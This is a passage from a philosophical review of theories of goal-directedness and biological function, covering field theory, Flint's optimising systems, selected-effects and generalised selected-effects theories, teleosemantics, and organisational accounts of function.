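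Babcock and McShea use "field" very broadly, to include chemical gradients in an embryo, mobile-phone signals, markets, advertising and the sloping bank that sends rain into a lake. A field can lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. On this definition, gravity and the sides of a bowl guide a marble much as sound guides a torpedo, and they accept that the marble is goal-directed, though only minimally.

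Proponents of field theory know that critics will call their concept of a field too broad, and reply that it is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism. That is a fair defence of the concept, but it does little to support field theory as a test for goals, because nobody proposes to test whether something has a goal by checking whether it contains a mechanism.

It is also unclear how much of the direction comes from the field. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the roundworm *C. elegans*, which lives among bacteria that may feed it or infect it. Some harmful bacteria smell like food, and the worms approach them, but after a bad experience they avoid the same smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the reversal must be due to a change in the worms. The torpedo wired backwards is similar, since the sound that would have guided it to the ship guides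 it away instead. Babcock and McShea can accept both cases, because they hold that a field is necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient. The field then explains how a thing can find its way to or from a place, but not which of the two it will do, and that is a large part of what we want to know when we ask about its goal.

If the marble and the torpedo both have goals, we need to explain why they seem so different. Babcock follows McShea in answering that the marble is simpler and we understand it better. Aristotle, who had no theory of gravitation, found it natural to say that rocks have a tendency of their own to go down. But how well we understand them can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers who build torpedoes understand them thoroughly and still talk about targets. Complexity is a more plausible explanation, but plenty of complex things, such as waterfalls, don't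 seem to have goals.

Babcock's main example of teleology in non-living nature is mineral evolution, a hypothesis that Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed in 2008. The clouds from which stars and planets form contain about a dozen minerals. As gravity pulls this material into larger bodies, heat and water turn the dozen into about 250, the same ones found in meteorites. Later processes on Earth, some involving living things, have raised the number to roughly 5,000. Babcock treats gravity, heat and water as fields. He argues that the early stage is plastic because the original minerals can begin anywhere in the cloud, and persistent because roughly the same 250 form despite accidents along the way.

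Babcock thinks minerals have functions as well. At 573°C, quartz changes its crystal structure and so remains quartz at temperatures where some other minerals break down, and he counts this change as functional for the quartz. Hazen and colleagues were more cautious, and said they were not equating the selection of minerals with Darwinian natural selection.

The meteorites are evidence that similar ingredients under similar conditions give similar products. That is a kind of plasticity, but it is weak evidence of persistence, which would require the process to go off course and recover. Another of Babcock's examples seems to count against persistence, because a rock whose minerals have been transformed by heat often fails to change back when it cools. Babcock takes such irreversible changes to give mineral evolution a direction, but a process can have a direction without compensating for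 any disturbance, as when a glacier grinds down a valley.

Babcock also quotes an objection by Minik Rosing, who found mineral evolution unsatisfactory because minerals do not pass on information, and identical ones will form again whenever the right conditions return. If plasticity is a mark of a goal, this objection helps Babcock, because plasticity means reaching the same end repeatedly. But by that definition, water also shows plasticity, since it turns to ice in every freezer.

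Babcock grants that his view is permissive, but he tries to make it acceptable by treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The more a thing can deviate from its path and still return, the more goal-directed it is. A falling rock comes lowest, then a marble in a bowl, then a hurricane and perhaps the mineral species, with the growth of organisms and human behaviour far above them. This would answer the objection if we had a way to measure the degrees. Lee and McShea's measures belong to the same research programme, but they rank the rock above the marble. A falling rock gets closer to the ground at every moment and scores 1, while a swinging marble scores close to 0. Until someone settles which scale is right, we learn very little about what a system will do from hearing that it is goal-directed to some degree.

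### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes a similar proposal in the literature on AI. It counts both a computer program solving a mathematical problem and a team of people building a house as optimising systems. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. Flint applies the definition to the whole system, builders and bricks together, without first dividing it into an optimiser and the thing it works on.

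One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by making (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it replaces its current estimate *x* with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the following steps bring it back towards √2, but only if the new value is within the basin. Values between 0 and about 15.8 lead to √2, small negative ones lead to −√2, and a value of 100 makes the estimates grow without limit. This fits Flint's remark that every basin has a finite extent, although he writes as though any number would do.

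Flint acknowledges that a ball in a valley meets the definition. He calls it a weak case because the ball recovers from changes to its position or speed, but not from a barrier across the slope or from being turned into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the larger system can also deal with the barrier. For Flint, the two systems differ in robustness, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

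The definition does exclude some simple systems. If we nudge one of the billiard balls moving around a table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so the system has no target that it reaches despite the disturbance. If we push a satellite into a new orbit, it stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water starts and ends in the same set of configurations, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

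Whether a cooling cup of coffee counts as an optimising system depends on how we describe it, and the definition does not tell us which description to use. It appears to qualify if we describe it by temperature, since many starting temperatures lead to a single final one. But if we describe the cup and the room by the arrangement of their molecules, the target takes up almost the whole basin, because nearly all the possible arrangements for a given amount of energy already have an even temperature. Flint makes this point about the universe as a whole, which is running down towards disorder, and concludes that it is at best an extremely weak optimising system.

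Flint does not claim that the ball has a goal. He regards goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimising systems, and puts a tree in the wider class but not the narrower one. A neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is in neither. So his definition does not fail by including the marble, but anyone who used it as a criterion for goals would have to say that the marble has one. *Defining optimization* says this result is common, since most definitions count any movement towards a stable state as optimisation, while most people are interested in optimisation because it is somehow unusual or impressive.

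Flint's idea of retargetability looks more useful for separating these cases. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to another room, but no such change will make a ball roll to another part of the valley. Like Nagel's condition, retargetability requires some part that we can alter separately from the thing being moved. Flint suggests that such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent. But they don't measure how clearly a thing has a goal. Flint counts a tree as an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells at once. A thermostat with a dial is much easier to retarget than a tree, but few people would conclude that it is more goal-directed.

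### Goals that a system never reaches

A theory based on persistence and plasticity can also miss real goals. A machine that always overshoots its target has a goal that it never reaches, and we need a way to distinguish it from a machine that has no goal. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. As the previous section mentioned, the obvious solution is to look at what the system would do in other circumstances, which resembles attempts to define fragility. Tugby's examples show that both approaches fail in the same cases.

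Scheffler's cat is crouching at a mousehole. The simplest proposal is that the cat has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if it would catch one that appeared. But suppose its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse came out. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so the proposal wrongly implies that it isn't hunting mice now. C. B. Martin used a case with the same structure against definitions of dispositions. He imagined a live wire attached to a device that would cut the power as soon as anything touched the wire. The wire is live, although no current would flow if we touched it.

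David Lewis repaired the definition of dispositions by requiring the thing to keep the relevant inner properties for long enough. For the cat, this means that it would catch the mouse if one appeared and the cat's state of mind and body stayed the same. This deals with the salmon, but not with interference from outside. A hawk might always be confused by strange shadows that its prey casts. It would keep all its inner properties and still miss. The repaired definition therefore implies that the hawk is not trying to catch its prey, although it is.

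The definition can also ascribe goals that the animal does not have. The cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream just as persistently if one appeared, but it is not crouching there to get cream. A defender might reply that crouching there helps the cat catch mice and does not help it get cream. This is true, but it shows only that the crouching is useful for catching mice, and behaviour can be useful for something without being aimed at it.

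We could try to exclude all the interference at once by saying that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles, but then we have to explain what an obstacle is. We can't list every obstacle, because indefinitely many things could come between a cat and a mouse. If an obstacle is whatever frustrates the cat's goal, the definition of a goal becomes circular. If an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, the condition is again empty. By that standard even the marble has the goal of reaching the rim of the bowl, since it would get there unless something, such as gravity, stopped it.

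Tugby does not claim to have ruled out every definition of this kind. He mentions a more promising approach to dispositions by Manley and Wasserman, on which a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of cases where something strikes it. On a similar account of goals, the salmon and the shadows could be harmless exceptions. But the cat would also go after cream in a high proportion of cases, and Tugby notes that critics see a risk of triviality in this approach too.

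His alternative, accepting goal-directedness as basic, would avoid the circle but would leave the liberality problem unsolved. He suggests that goal-directedness might be a kind of power, as fragility is a power to break. Philosophers who believe in powers hold that each one is in some sense directed at its effect. Someone who takes this approach must therefore explain why a cat's power to catch mice is a goal while salt's power to dissolve is not.

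Hill and colleagues start from failure instead of trying to repair a theory of success. They argue that all goal-directed activities can go well or badly. A blood clot, for instance, has to form in the right place when there is an injury, and stop growing in time. Clotting starts when platelets respond to a short, repeating sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker. Because the marker and the injury do not always occur together, the system can make a mistake. The fatty deposits in a diseased artery may expose the same sequence, and the clot that forms there can block the artery.

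Hill and colleagues use this to answer an objection that Matthen and Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells in the same organised way it attacks an infection, so Nagel seems forced to say that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the body's cells carry a marker that the system cannot distinguish from an infection's.

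This is a sensible description of the disease, but it takes the goal for granted. Their definition of a marker already mentions the organism's goal, and they start from goals they expect everyone to accept, such as nutrition and escape from predators. That is fine, since they want to describe goal-directedness before explaining it, but it means we cannot use markers to find out whether something has a goal.

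Even so, the idea distinguishes the torpedo and the thermostat from the marble and the coffee in the table above. A torpedo steers by sound, so whales can draw it off course, and a lamp beside a thermostat's sensor will mislead it. The marble and the coffee do not respond to anything that stands in for their final state, so a marble that stops in a dent halfway down the bowl hasn't mistaken the dent for the bottom. Nagel's condition divides the systems the same way, for a related reason. Where the correction is separate from the disturbance, some signal has to connect them, and signals can mislead. Hill and colleagues are writing about organisms, and might not agree that a misled thermostat has made a mistake by any standard except its owner's.

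### Functions as contributions to goals

Nagel and Boorse, like Tugby, explained functions as contributions to goals. In Tugby's example, shivering has the function of contributing to the goal of keeping the body at 37°C. If the theory of goals ascribes goals too freely, these accounts will also ascribe functions too freely.

If the marble has the goal of coming to rest at the bottom of the bowl, then the slope has the function of guiding it there, and friction has the function of stopping it. If the coffee has the goal of reaching room temperature, then the thin wall of the cup has the function of letting heat out, and a well-insulated cup is defective. If the marble's goal is only minimal, these functions are minimal too, but they remain. The problem of failure also applies to functions. If nothing about the cat determines whether it is waiting for a mouse or a bird, then nothing determines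 what its crouching is for.

Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini avoid ascribing a goal to the marble by restricting which goals count. On their account, a function is a stable contribution to a goal of an organism, and the basic goals are biological ones such as survival. The slope of the bowl has no such function unless someone uses the bowl to collect marbles. But this excludes the marble because it is not an organism, whether or not it shows persistence and plasticity. Maley and Piccinini therefore need another reason for saying that survival is a goal of organisms but the bottom of the bowl is not a goal of the marble.

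## Functions defined by selection history

The slope of a bowl guides a marble to the bottom, but the slope isn't there because it guides marbles. In 1973 Larry Wright built an account of functions on this kind of "because". On his formula, the function of X is F if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does F.
2. F results from X's being there.

The heart meets both conditions with respect to pumping blood. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from having a heart. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't why animals have them, so making the noise isn't their function. A thermostat meets the conditions too, because someone put it on the wall to control the temperature. The formula concerns why a thing exists rather than how it behaves, so it doesn't require the thing to recover from disturbances.

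Wright was explaining the function *of* a thing, which is narrower than what the thing happens to function *as*. Grim (1977) illustrates the difference in *Further Notes on Functions* with his stuffed moose head, which functions as a hat rack but is really a decoration.

### Boorse's counterexamples

Christopher Boorse attacked the formula in 1976 with two counterexamples. In one, a scientist builds a laser and connects it to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He turns on the machine and notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break lets the gas escape, and it remains unmended because the gas escapes, so by Wright's formula the function of the break is to release the gas.

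The other case is a man whose obesity discourages him from exercising and who remains obese because he doesn't exercise. The formula therefore implies that the function of his obesity is to prevent exercise. A candle flame raises the same problem, because it draws in the air that keeps it burning.

These cases depend on an ambiguity in "X is there because it does F", which can explain how X came to be there or why it remains. The release of gas explains only why the break in the hose remained. A defender of Wright might exclude the break by accepting only explanations of how a thing came to be there, but this would also exclude hearts, because no heart pumped blood before it existed. The pumping of its ancestors' hearts helps to explain why a newborn mouse has a heart. The formula therefore works for hearts only if we apply it to a whole series of them, in which the effects of earlier members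 help to explain the later ones.

### The selected-effects theory

Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed this idea into the selected-effects theory, which holds that a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. *Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat, 2021) quotes Neander's 1991 definition, which applies to the parts and traits of organisms. On this definition, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of the same type did that increased the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. Inclusive fitness includes help to relatives as well as an animal's own offspring. A worker bee's sting can therefore have the function of defending the hive, although it generally increases the queen's number of offspring rather than the worker's.

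Zebra stripes show how the explanation works. According to the leading theory, biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones. This is part of the reason why zebras have stripes today. Garson thinks this history explains why stripes occur in the population, but he doubts that it explains why a particular zebra has them, since that depends on the zebra's genes and development. Rare traits can have functions too. About 1% of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and the features of this form still have functions.

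The break in the hose has no function on this theory, because nothing in its past resembles selection. No earlier breaks helped to produce later ones by giving off gas, and no rival breaks disappeared because they gave off none. The obese man is slightly more complicated, because the human ability to store fat may well be a product of selection. If so, its function is presumably to provide energy when food is short, since it is hard to believe that our ancestors left more offspring by avoiding exercise. The flame and the marble have no history of selection, whereas a bacterium's way of swimming towards oxygen almost certainly does. In these cases the theory agrees with what most people would say.

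Defining functions by selection history also allows for malfunction. A heart has the function of pumping because of its history, not its present condition, so it can have that function even when it is unable to pump. Garson compares having a function to being an igneous rock, which also depends on how a thing came about.

### New traits and chance duplicates

A drawback of this answer is that nothing can have a function until it has a history of selection. If a mutation gave one zebra a coat that repelled flies twice as well, the coat would help that zebra all its life, but repelling flies that well would not be its function. Its descendants' coats would acquire that function after some generations of selection, though they would work in exactly the same way. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses a version of this objection that Ulrich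 Krohs raised against Millikan.

*Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (Dussault and Bouchard, 2025) describes a similar delay in ecosystems. Many trees in Samoa rely on fruit-eating animals to spread their seeds. In the early 1990s, cyclones and fires damaged the forests. One species of flying fox lost 90% of its population and another lost less than 10%, and species that had previously spread few seeds kept seed dispersal going. An ecologist who wants to know whether a forest will recover from the next cyclone has good reason to say that such a reserve species already has a role. But if functions depend on past effects, a species that has never spread seeds does not have the function of spreading them.

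In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by coincidence assembling an exact copy of him, Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's, but selection did not produce it. If functions depend on selection history, the heart therefore lacks the function of pumping and cannot malfunction if it stops. Under the system-property theory, by contrast, the accidental thermostat from the scrapyard has the same goal as one from a factory. The history seems irrelevant to someone who only wants to predict what Swampman or the thermostat will do next.

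Defenders mostly accept these consequences. William Harvey worked out the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have meant anything about natural selection. But Millikan distinguished her project from an analysis of what people mean by their words. Garson, who follows her, compares the theory with the statement that water is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition wouldn't be water, and on this view Swampman's heart is a similar case. The comparison holds only if selection is what the things we credit with functions have in common, and the Samoan animals suggest it isn't always. Garson accepts that biologists also use "function" in other ways, and claims to explain only the sense in which a part can malfunction.

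In *Functions* (1987), Bigelow and Pargetter proposed a forward-looking theory, on which a trait has a function if it tends to help its bearer survive and reproduce. The mutant zebra's coat then has a function from the start. But this gives up the connection that Wright's formula was meant to capture, because the coat has a function before that function has done anything to explain why the coat is there.

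### Clay crystals and ball bearings

Some non-living things may undergo selection too. Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals probably can, under certain conditions. A crystal grows by adding layers, and the new layers can copy irregularities in the old ones. When the crystal splits, each piece can go on growing with the same pattern. If crystals with one pattern split more readily than others, that pattern will spread. Selection then seems to have favoured the pattern because it makes crystals split readily. Yet, as Garson says, a crystal that doesn't split isn't malfunctioning.

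Kenneth Schaffner devised a similar case with a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they eventually far outnumber the rough ones. Schaffner thought we wouldn't want to say that the bearings' smoothness has a function.

Neander's definition excludes both cases because it covers only organisms. Maley and Piccinini placed the same restriction on goals, and Neander's needs the same kind of defence. That defence would have to explain why selection gives functions to hearts but not to crystals.

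### Garson's generalised theory

Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that the sense of selection used so far, in which some things reproduce more than others, is too narrow. On his generalised selected-effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more or last longer than its alternatives in a population.

One of Garson's main examples is the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. As Bourrat describes it, a developing mammal's brain loses many of the synapses it first forms. A synapse that is seldom active disappears, and activity at some synapses can trigger the loss of others. The surviving synapses don't make copies of themselves. But if one survived because it often responded to a certain sound, then under Garson's theory, it can have the function of responding to that sound. Learning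 by trial and error works in a similar way. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and so keep the piercing cry and drop the other. Fernando (2012) reviewed theories that describe the brain in Darwinian terms and found that most involve selection but nothing that passes on information to copies of itself.

Garson's main argument for the generalised theory is that anyone who accepts functions that come from reproduction has no good reason to reject functions that come from retention. The case for the traditional theory was that selection explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Retention, in which a trait lasts longer than the alternatives, also does both. The infant cries piercingly because piercing cries brought its father, and if a sore throat turns the cry into a croak, the cry has malfunctioned.

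Brandon Conley replies that the traditional theory can already account for synapses. Millikan held that a thing can derive its function from whatever produces it. If evolution gave the brain a pruning mechanism whose function is to produce useful connections, the connections it keeps have functions too, even though they never reproduce. Roloff (2023) also defends the reproduction requirement in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, arguing that functions based on retention explain too little to be more than a marginal case.

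Addiction is a case where it matters which of them is right. If someone's reward system learns to pursue cocaine at the expense of food and sex, Garson is willing to say that it has acquired the function of pursuing cocaine, which conflicts with its evolved function. If its learned functions had to derive from the evolved one, it would be more natural to say that the system is malfunctioning. Harriet Fagerberg objects to such conflicts between functions. Garson replies that the traditional theory also allows them, because selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals. In water striders, for example, sexual aggression may help a male but harm his group.

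### Hard rocks and soft rocks

The parity argument also seems to apply to rocks. In an example from Justine Kingsbury, waves on a beach wear away the softer rocks first, until only hard ones are left. These remain because their hardness resists erosion. On the generalised theory, the function of their hardness would be to resist erosion, and a hard rock that wore away would have malfunctioned.

Bourrat accepts that the hardness has a function but considers it an uninteresting one. He cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who in 1989 described the weathering of granite as natural selection. The feldspar and mica in granite turn to clay, while the quartz lasts and becomes the sand of most beaches. Van Valen thought this was still selection, though the lack of reproduction limits what it can achieve. A collection of rocks can only shrink, but when animals reproduce, a useful variation can spread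 and later variations can build on it, which is how eyes and hearts can evolve.

To make "uninteresting" more precise, Bourrat suggests measuring degrees of function, starting from the Price equation. In the simple case where no individual changes and offspring are exactly like their parents, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄.

Here *z* is the value of a trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. Each individual contributes *w* to the next stage, counting its own survival and any offspring, and w̄ is the average of *w*. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait contribute more.

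Suppose a beach has 50 hard rocks (*z* = 1) and 50 soft ones (*z* = 0), and that 40 hard and 10 soft ones remain a century later. Then *w* averages 0.8 for the hard rocks, 0.2 for the soft ones and 0.5 overall. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and dividing by the overall average of 0.5 gives 0.3, which is the rise in the proportion of hard rocks from 50% to 80%. Similarly, if half the zebras in a herd have stripes, and each striped zebra leaves 1.6 descendants on average and each plain one 0.4, the proportion with stripes also rises from 50% to 80%.

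Over a single step, then, the rocks and the zebras get the same score. Bourrat expects cases of mere persistence to score much lower in general. This could be right over long periods, since zebras can go on acquiring better traits, while no rock will ever be harder than the hardest one at the start. But a trait's frequency can't rise once every animal in the species has it, so hearts have scored zero for most of their history, unless we also count the defective hearts that selection removes.

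### Garson's population condition

Garson wants to exclude the rocks altogether. He argues that a theory of functions should fit the way biologists ascribe them, and biologists don't say that rocks or hurricanes can fail to work properly. This argument doesn't rely on the intuition that rocks have no functions. He excludes the rocks on the grounds that selection takes place in a population, and the rocks on a beach don't form one.

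Garson at first required the members of a population to affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. Scattered rocks don't meet this condition, because each wears away at the same rate whatever happens to the others. But Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind against one another, and the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson then added that each member must affect many others, not only its neighbours. Critics soon described rocks that meet this condition too. Bourrat's example was stones small enough for every wave to lift and mix, Peter Schulte's was a rockfall, and Conley's was a rock tumbler.

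Schulte's diagnosis was that the rocks don't compete. A mouse that reaches a food pellet before a slower mouse harms its rival by benefiting itself, whereas a hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears down slightly too. Garson (2024) thinks this is nearly right, but points out that animals in a population also help one another, for instance to reach water. *Functions and Populations* therefore defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that draw on common resources, where each one's use of those resources affects the others' prospects by making it easier or harder for them to use them.

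| Collection | Do members affect one another's survival? | Does each affect many others? | Do they do so by using a shared resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks scattered on a beach | no | no | no |
| Rocks in a pile | yes | no | no |
| Rocks in a tumbler | yes | yes | no |
| Synapses in a developing brain | yes | probably | depends on the mechanism |
| Bacteria with unlimited food | no | no | no |
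| Candles under one glass | yes | yes | yes |

The new condition excludes all the rocks, but it is less clear whether it excludes the synapses. If they compete for a limited supply of some chemical that keeps them alive, they form a population. If an active synapse sends out a signal that destroys inactive ones, the synapses may fail the condition, as the rocks in the tumbler do. It is odd for the functions of synapses to depend on which process occurs, because either would explain equally well why the surviving synapses are there.

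Richard Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria growing in more food than they can use. The strain that divides faster becomes more common, and Lewontin counted this as natural selection. But neither strain affects the other's access to food, so on Garson's account the trait that speeds up division gains no function. Bourrat used this case against Garson's earlier condition, and it also counts against the later one.

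Garson argues in his defence that functions must not depend on anyone's point of view. "The wolves of Idaho" are a population only because somebody drew the borders of Idaho, whereas animals affect one another whether or not anybody is studying them. This is a good reason not to define populations by arbitrary boundaries, but it doesn't show that the members of a population must share resources, because the difference between two strains' growth rates doesn't depend on anyone's point of view either.

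The candles suggest that the condition is also too liberal. Burning candles of different heights under one large glass use the same oxygen, so each makes the others go out sooner. The tallest usually goes out first, because hot, spent air collects at the top. The short candles last longer because their height keeps their flames in fresher air, and on the 2024 definition, doing so seems to be a function of their height. Clay crystals growing from the same solution use up a shared supply too. Garson could reply that candles and crystals don't really *use* anything, but he would then have to explain what using is without relying on functions or goals.

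### Competition between species

Garson's definition includes the words "of the same type" to deal with competition between species. Grey squirrels, for example, have displaced red squirrels from much of Britain, and they digest acorns better. Suppose this ability helped the greys outlast the reds but had never given some greys an advantage over others. If the two species counted as one population, the ability would gain a function merely because the greys had met a competitor.

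In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, Dussault (2026) argues that the clause fails on either of two readings. If "the same type" means the same species, the restriction is arbitrary, which was Garson's own complaint about the traditional theory's demand for reproduction. On a more principled reading, competition between species does create functions. Dussault and Bouchard had already suggested one such reading for ecosystems, which are of the same type if they compete for the same resource. By that standard, grey and red squirrels are of the same type.

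Dussault proposes restricting functions to "selection for service". Presumably this means selection must favour a thing for what it does for some larger system, as it favours hearts for what they do for animals. Rocks and crystals would then have no functions, while synapses could still have them. But the proposal requires an account of what it means to serve a system, which a history of selection doesn't supply.

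### Cheap functions and cheap meanings

On a teleosemantic theory, ascribing unwanted functions may lead to ascribing unwanted meanings. Some lumps of clay on a riverbank might swell when they get wet, which closes their cracks, keeps more water out, and so helps them outlast the other lumps. If this is enough for a function, then swelling has the function of closing the cracks when water arrives, and on a simple teleosemantic theory the swollen state represents water. Antifreeze also makes some clays swell. On the same theory, a lump that swelled in antifreeze would misrepresent it as water, which is the same sort of mistake Dretske's bird made when it pecked at the red bead.

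Few people think a lump of clay can be wrong about anything. A teleosemantic theory could exclude the clay by adding a requirement, such as that another part of the system must use the state. But then the added requirement, not the function, excludes the clay, so functions explain less about representation than they seemed to.

Bourrat recognises that if it takes little to have a function, too many mental states could count as representations. Too many conditions could also count as disorders, because Jerome Wakefield defines a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Bourrat answers that representation and disorder might come in degrees, as functions do. It isn't clear how degrees would apply to error. The clay might represent water only very weakly, but its swollen state would still misrepresent the antifreeze.

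We also can't exclude the clay by saying that a thing has a function only if somebody takes an interest in it. Garson points out that teleosemantics is supposed to explain mental states that are about something, so its theory of function must not depend on them.

Restricting functions to products of natural selection would rule out the clay, but would make the bird's mistake harder to explain, because the bird learned to peck at red pellets, which its ancestors may never have seen. The generalised theory can explain the mistake directly, since learning kept the response that brought food. A similar explanation might cover neural networks if training is a kind of selection. The theory also lets Swampman's brain states acquire functions as he learns. His first words mean nothing, because none of his brain states has a function yet, but he will keep some responses and drop others, and the brain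 states behind the ones he keeps can begin to represent things.

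## Functions defined by self-maintenance

Swampman's heart keeps him alive from his first moment, but the selected-effects theory gives it no function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object more generally that if a part's function depends only on past selection, we can know the function without knowing anything about what the part does for the animal now. They keep Wright's idea that a heart is there because it pumps blood, but they explain this by processes in the living animal. On their organisational account, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part.

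A candle flame is a simple example of self-maintenance. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, turns wax into vapour and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. If it stopped doing this, it would go out. The flame is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so it lasts only while energy and matter flow through it, and its own activity helps keep them flowing. A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs no such flow to stay there, so it does not maintain itself.

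Mossio and colleagues think that self-maintenance also supplies a standard of success. The flame must do these things to continue existing, so they take the conditions of its existence to be the norms of its activity. This step is open to doubt, because few people would say that a flame that goes out in a draught has failed at anything, and it isn't clear why it should matter that the flame had kept itself alight until then.

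### The three conditions

Self-maintenance is not enough for functions on this account. A trait *T* of a system *S* has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

1. *T* contributes to maintaining the organisation of *S*.
2. The organisation of *S* exerts constraints that help to produce and maintain *T*.
3. *S* is organisationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

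A constraint is something that controls a flow of energy or matter, as a cell's membrane controls the concentration of chemicals inside the cell.

The heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells, takes waste away and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body in turn grows the heart and keeps its cells alive. The body is also differentiated, since it produces lungs, kidneys and other organs that do different jobs. Swampman's heart meets the conditions just as well as Davidson's. So does the coat of the mutant zebra, if keeping flies away helps keep the zebra alive. An organ that was useful to an animal's ancestors but now does nothing has lost its function.

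| Candidate | Helps to maintain the system? | Does the system produce and maintain it? | Is the system differentiated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy heart | yes | yes | yes | has a function |
| The oxygen we breathe | yes | no | yes | useful, but has no function |
| A heart too weak to pump | no | yes | yes | dysfunctional |
| The hot gas in a candle flame | yes | yes | no | has no function |

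A wall thermostat also fails the second condition, because it doesn't belong to a system that keeps rebuilding it. Mossio and colleagues leave artefacts for later work, but *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function* (Artiga 2011) says the account could apply to technology as well as biology.

The weak heart is a harder case than the table suggests. It fails the first condition, so on a literal reading it has no function to fail at. Mossio and colleagues answer that functions belong to a class of systems with the same kind of organisation. Members of a class may have several ways of staying alive, called regimes of self-maintenance. A person who goes blind can change to a regime that doesn't depend on sight, but every human regime requires blood to be pumped, so the weak heart counts as defective. But this standard comes from how other human bodies work, and the account was attractive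 because it would find the standard in the patient's own body.

Regimes also allow two effects that are usually given as examples of non-functions to count as functions. According to Mossio and colleagues, the nose has the primary function of warming and moistening air and may have the secondary function of holding up spectacles. The sound of the heartbeat may likewise have the secondary function of helping doctors make a diagnosis, since a patient who gets the right treatment goes on maintaining the heart. Calling these functions secondary makes them easier to accept, but Mossio and colleagues also say that a trait is dysfunctional if it fails at a secondary function. A nose too flat for spectacles would then be dysfunctional in someone who relied on them.

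### Flames, hurricanes and differentiation

The third condition is meant to exclude flames and hurricanes. A flame contains many different chemicals, but Mossio and colleagues distinguish this material complexity from differentiation. The chemicals all help to produce a single pattern, the flame, and this pattern keeps the burning going. No chemical makes a distinct contribution, so none has a function. They say the same of hurricanes and of the water cycle, which Michael Ruse had used to argue that circular causes are not enough for functions.

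Mossio and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary set of molecules. At first the set contains only one kind of molecule, which copies itself, and nothing in the set has a function, however complicated the molecule is. Then some of the molecules begin to make another kind, which forms a membrane around the set and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The copying molecules and the membrane now contribute to maintaining the set in different ways, so both have functions. The example doesn't require the set to be alive. Mossio and colleagues leave open whether non-living systems could have functions, but say that all known systems of the right kind are living.

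Mossio and colleagues must count structures rather than effects, because a flame has several effects that help to keep it burning. This makes hurricanes a harder case than flames. A ring of thunderstorms surrounds the calm eye of a hurricane. Warm, moist air rises in the ring, and a separate flow high above carries the air outwards. If this outflow stopped, air would build up at the centre and the storm would weaken. The ring and the outflow are in different places, do different things and depend on each other. The clouds and rivers of the water cycle seem at least as distinct. Mossio and colleagues could answer that the ring and the outflow are two stretches of one circulation, but then they would have to explain why the same is not true of the heart and the arteries.

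The best explanation of the difference between a body and a hurricane may be that a body builds its organs, whereas a hurricane only moves air around. Mossio and colleagues require the system to generate its own structures. But a hurricane also generates its ring of thunderstorms in some sense, so this requirement needs a stricter account of what counts as building.

Their later work relies less on differentiation and more on closure, which means that each part of a system helps maintain the conditions the other parts depend on. In 2009 they used the word loosely enough to include the flame. *Biological organization and cross-generation functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) reserves it for systems with several mutually dependent constraints and makes closure the third condition. This excludes a flame, which has only one structure that acts as a constraint. The hurricane remains a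 problem for the same reason as before.

### Functions that serve offspring

Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, but they never meet all three conditions in the same animal. They meet the second condition in the father, because he produces them, but not the first, because they do nothing to keep him alive. In the offspring they meet the first condition, because they helped to produce it, but not the second, because the offspring did not produce them.

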